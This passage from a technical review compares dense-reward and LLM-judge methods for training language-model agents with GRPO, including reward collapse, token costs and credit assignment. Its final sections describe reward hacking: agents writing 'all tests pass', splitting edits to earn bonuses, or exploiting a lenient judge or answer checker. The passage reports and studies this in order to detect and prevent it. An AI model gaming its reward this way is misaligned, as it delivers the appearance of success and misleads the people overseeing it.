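Training on the environment's reward alone took the robot about 1.8 times as many environment steps to reach success rates between 20% and 60% as training with the added scores. The final success rate was 76% with the added scores and 69% without them. Each figure is an average over five runs.

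Adding the score itself is the method that lets an agent in the corridor earn more reward by waiting. Kwok and colleagues limit this risk by adding scores only to successful attempts, so a robot that waits forever gets no bonus. But one that succeeds slowly could still collect more reward than one that succeeds quickly. Success rates don't show whether this happened, but the time per successful attempt would.

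It is also unclear how much the judgements themselves contributed. Giving extra reward to every step of a successful attempt might speed up learning even if the scores were uninformative. Replacing each score with a constant, or with the share of the attempt that had elapsed, could test this.

The gain was smaller in mathematics. Kwok and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the MATH problem set, sampling 16 answers per problem. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare the answers in a pivot tournament and added the result to the reward with a weight of 0.1. Training needed about 1.1 times fewer updates to reach the same accuracy. This signal can distinguish between answers even when all 16 fail, but it scores whole answers, so it can't show which step went wrong.

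Both experiments used model judgements, and neither comparison includes the compute used to produce them. Kwok and colleagues leave per-step rewards for multi-turn agents to future work.

### How a tiny bonus took over training

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, rewarded ALFWorld agents for predicting what they would observe next, such as their location and whether objects would be visible. A program checked the predictions against the actual observations by fixed rules, so this signal involved no model judgement. The bonus at each step was

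0.1 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

where Φₜ is the accuracy of the prediction, from 0 to 1. The bonuses in an attempt add up to at most 0.1, while completing the task earns 10.

Under standard GRPO, the bonus nevertheless reduced the success rate to zero or near zero for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The agents predicted almost perfectly but kept acting until they reached the 50-step limit, without completing the task. Wang compares this to the "dark room" problem, a thought experiment about an agent that avoids surprise by staying somewhere completely predictable.

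The cause was GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. When all attempts in a group fail, their rewards differ only by the small bonuses and penalties. The division then enlarges these differences, as in this invented group of four failed attempts:

| Bonus | Bonus minus average | After division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | +0.04 | +1.46 |
| 0.05 | +0.01 | +0.37 |
| 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.73 |
| 0.01 | −0.03 | −1.10 |

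If one of four attempts had completed the task and the others had earned nothing, the successful attempt's advantage would be 1.73. The best failed attempt in the table has an advantage almost as large. Making the bonuses ten times smaller also makes the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the last column stays the same. Wang tested weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the success rate ended at 1% or less with each.

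Removing parts of the method from training with the 4-billion-parameter model confirmed this explanation.

| Training | Success near the end |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no prediction bonus | 49.5% |
| Standard GRPO with the bonus | 1.0% |
| With the bonus, leaving out groups where every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| With the bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% |

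Without the division, training worked normally, but the prediction bonus gave no benefit. Most of these variants were run only once, so the small differences between those that trained normally mean little. The collapse occurred in all 11 runs that kept the bonus and the standard division with no countermeasure.

The bonus resembles potential-based shaping, but the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't apply. A potential must depend only on the state, whereas Φ here depends on the predictions of the policy being trained. Even with a valid potential, the division could still enlarge differences between individual steps.

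The same arithmetic applies to a language model's scores. In the MATH experiment by Kwok and colleagues, the judge's score had a weight of 0.1. If the program divided by the group's standard deviation, that would cancel the weight in groups where the answers differed only in the judge's score. Their gain shows that a score with a small weight can still help, presumably because better reasoning earned a higher score.

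Random errors in a judge's scores could also harm training. When Wang replaced the prediction bonus with random numbers of the same variance, success fell to 23.4%. The agent couldn't control this noise, but the division turned it into large, meaningless updates.

Short experiments can miss such failures. Early in training, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter agents did better with the bonus than without it. But the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate peaked at 34.4% after 25 updates and fell to zero after 85.

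Wang also used the correct predictions as an additional training target instead of a reward. The success rate rose to 69.3%, but it reached 76.0% with shuffled predictions and 73.4% with random words from a fixed format. The extra training helped, apparently regardless of the predictions' content. A study of judge scores could use the same control by training one agent on shuffled scores.

### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal time

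Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured how much the tokens needed to produce a dense signal matter. They calculated step rewards from repeated runs instead of model judgements. They cut each mathematics solution at five points and had the policy finish it four times from each cut. Each segment's reward was the change in the share of correct answers from its start to its end.

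The table compares this method with ordinary GRPO for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| What both methods had the same amount of | Accuracy compared with GRPO |
|---|---|
| Training updates | +1.5 points |
| GPU time | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |

The extra solutions made up 91% of all generated tokens. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, the dense method made 50 updates, compared with 584 for ordinary GRPO. The gap was smaller when both methods had the same GPU time, because generating text in large batches takes less time per token than training on it.

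Sampling one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the performance loss at equal tokens to 6.8 points. In a separate experiment with longer solutions, Singh and colleagues gave four dense methods as much GPU time as ordinary GRPO, and none beat it. The two closest trailed by 1.1 points, and for one of them the difference could be due to chance.

Singh and colleagues also compared the direction of the signal with an independent estimate of the best direction. The part of the dense update that went beyond reweighting whole solutions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with that estimate. Even so, the method only matched GRPO at an equal number of updates when the signal had a low weight, and it lost 12.4 points when the weight was high. In the high-weight runs, the similarity stayed at 0.97 or above while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. They suspect that training optimized the signal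 too strongly. Good Q-alignment might also fail to predict how training will go, because it measures agreement without running the training.

These losses don't apply directly to a prompted judge, which reads an attempt instead of finishing it many times, but a judge also takes time. In training with *SeekJudge*, each round of interaction took 58.5 seconds when judging began after the attempt, including 18.3 seconds of overhead, mostly spent waiting for the judge. Starting part of the judging during the attempt cut the round to 48.8 seconds and the overhead to 7.9 seconds.

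Even the lower overhead makes a round about 19% longer. A judge that added that much time to every update would shorten training if it reduced the number of updates by a factor of 1.8, but not if it reduced it by a factor of 1.1. Comparisons with ordinary training should therefore report updates, tokens and time, including the judge's share.

A fair comparison also needs a well-tuned baseline. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues doubled the learning rate of ordinary GRPO with Qwen3-0.6B, and accuracy rose by 1.9 points. This was a larger gain than the dense reward produced with the other model when the methods were compared at the same number of updates.

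### Too much credit for a lucky action

Step credit can also come from attempts already collected, without extra runs or a judge. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO for agents, finds states that several attempts visited and compares what happened after each action there. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 87.5% of ALFWorld tasks when trained with GiGPO and 72.8% when trained with GRPO, so dense credit can help considerably even without model judgements.

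GiGPO's weakness is that it judges some actions on very little evidence. Li and colleagues describe a state that eight attempts visited. Seven took action A, and six of those succeeded. The other took action B and succeeded. GiGPO gives B more credit than A, though a single success is weak evidence about B. The share of states with this kind of imbalance grew from 9% to 28% during training, because the policy increasingly favoured one action and tried others only occasionally.

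Their method, ECPO, corrects the credit in two ways. It first moves each action's success rate towards the average for the state, which is 0.875 here:

(n × success rate + 2 × average) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of attempts that took the action. B's rate falls from 1 to 0.917, while A's rises slightly from 0.857 to 0.861. ECPO then rescales the differences and multiplies them by a reliability weight. This weight is roughly the share of the variation in outcomes that the choice of action explains.

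| Action | Successes | Average credit, GiGPO | Credit, ECPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 7 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| B | 1 of 1 | +0.38 | +0.03 |

The credits assume a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In this example, the reliability weight causes most of the reduction in B's credit. It is only 0.02 because A led to both success and failure. Without it, the rescaling would undo the first correction and give B a credit of 1.34. B still ranks above A because moving B's rate towards the average cannot take it below the average. The experiments also set a minimum reliability for some states, where the credit may shrink less.

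ECPO raised success from 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it beat GiGPO by only 1.1 points on ALFWorld and 2.3 points on WebShop. All results are averages over three runs.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, address the same problem by comparing actions only when both have supporting evidence. They give a comparison more weight when more attempts support it, and they take the actions from one half of the attempts and the evidence from the other. This improved success by 0.5 to 1.5 points with Qwen2.5 models and by 4 to 5 points on WebShop with Qwen3 models, again over three runs.

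A judge that scores each action once poses a similar risk. Its errors partly cancel for a common action, which receives many scores, but one overly generous score for a rare action has nothing to offset it. Developers could apply the same corrections to judge scores if the errors are random.

### When the step rewards are correct

Experiments with exact solvers show how much step rewards can help when few of them are wrong. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three puzzle games. An action earned +1 if the solver rated it among the best, 0 if it was any other legal action, and −1 if it was illegal. The table shows the share of games won.

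| Game | GRPO | *VinePPO* method | Solver's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.2% | 6.8% | 28.4% |
| Sudoku | 29.0% | 0.0% | 80.6% |
| Minesweeper | 4.2% | 3.0% | 32.6% |

An agent can't accumulate reward by waiting in this method, because the program credits each action only with its own rating. The program doesn't need to add up later rewards because the solver has already looked ahead.

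The comparison exaggerates the benefit of the rewards alone. At each step, the agent proposed four actions and the program carried out one that the solver rated highest, so the agent also trained in better states. The methods used different amounts of compute, too.

Most tasks that need a language model's judgement have no such solver. Yuan and colleagues also tried using a strong language model as the reference for tool-using agents, and this did better than GRPO on held-out tasks. But they warn that feedback from models can be noisy or biased, and that agents can exploit it.

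### Optimizing against the judge's mistakes

An agent in training repeats whatever earns reward, so it can fall into reward hacking, where it repeats behaviour that the judge wrongly scores highly. For example, a coding agent might learn to write "all tests pass" after each step, or to split one useful edit into ten small ones that each earn a bonus.

A test on a fixed set of attempts can miss this. Suppose one attempt in 200 uses a trick that never completes the task but that the judge always accepts. If the judge makes no other mistakes, it is 99.5% accurate on these attempts. Suppose also that the other attempts succeed 30% of the time, and that each round of training makes the agent imitate the attempts that passed. The ratio of attempts that use the trick to those that don't then grows by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, per round. After five rounds, about two thirds of all attempts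 use the trick, but the judge's accuracy on the original test set is still 99.5%.

*SeekJudge* measured the effect during training by having both the judge and the environment's rules grade the same attempts by Qwen3-VL-8B over 75 updates. The table shows averages for three groups of tasks, in percentage points.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the rules' pass rate | Judge's rate minus rules' rate, start | Judge's rate minus rules' rate, end |
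|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SeekJudge* | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge started out stricter than the rules and ended up much more lenient, with its pass rate rising 25 points more than the pass rate under the rules. An earlier check on a fixed set would have given little warning of this. On 278 attempts with human verdicts, CUAJudge scored higher than OS-Themis when both used the same backbone (F1 of 66.7 compared with 59.8), yet OS-Themis had a much smaller excess rise in pass rate.

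The rules are sometimes wrong too. In a separate collection of about 1,000 attempts, a strong judge's verdict differed from that of the rules on 71. A person who checked these without knowing which verdict came from the judge agreed with the judge on 48. Some of the unexplained rise may therefore be real success that the rules missed, although this seems unlikely to account for all 25 points.

The measurements also mostly concern verdicts on whole attempts rather than scores for steps. CUAJudge and OS-Themis gave only pass-or-fail verdicts, and the training averaged *SeekJudge*'s step scores. An agent that receives a score for every action has more opportunities to exploit errors, but these experiments don't show how much worse the problem becomes.

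Even simple rules can reward unintended behaviour. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the program that checked mathematics answers also accepted answers outside the required box, so the models gradually stopped using the box. A stricter check prevented this without lowering accuracy. Wang's prediction bonus went wrong even though there was no grading error, because it rewarded accurate predictions, which weren't the goal of the task.

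Developers can check for reward hacking by regularly grading a sample of new attempts from the current policy with a method that doesn't supply the reward, such as hidden tests or human review. If the judge's scores keep rising while the independent results stay flat, they can stop training or correct the judge. Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero also limits the damage, because inflated scores from the judge can't raise the total return. This protection holds only if the training method preserves that total, which GRPO's division of single-step rewards does not.
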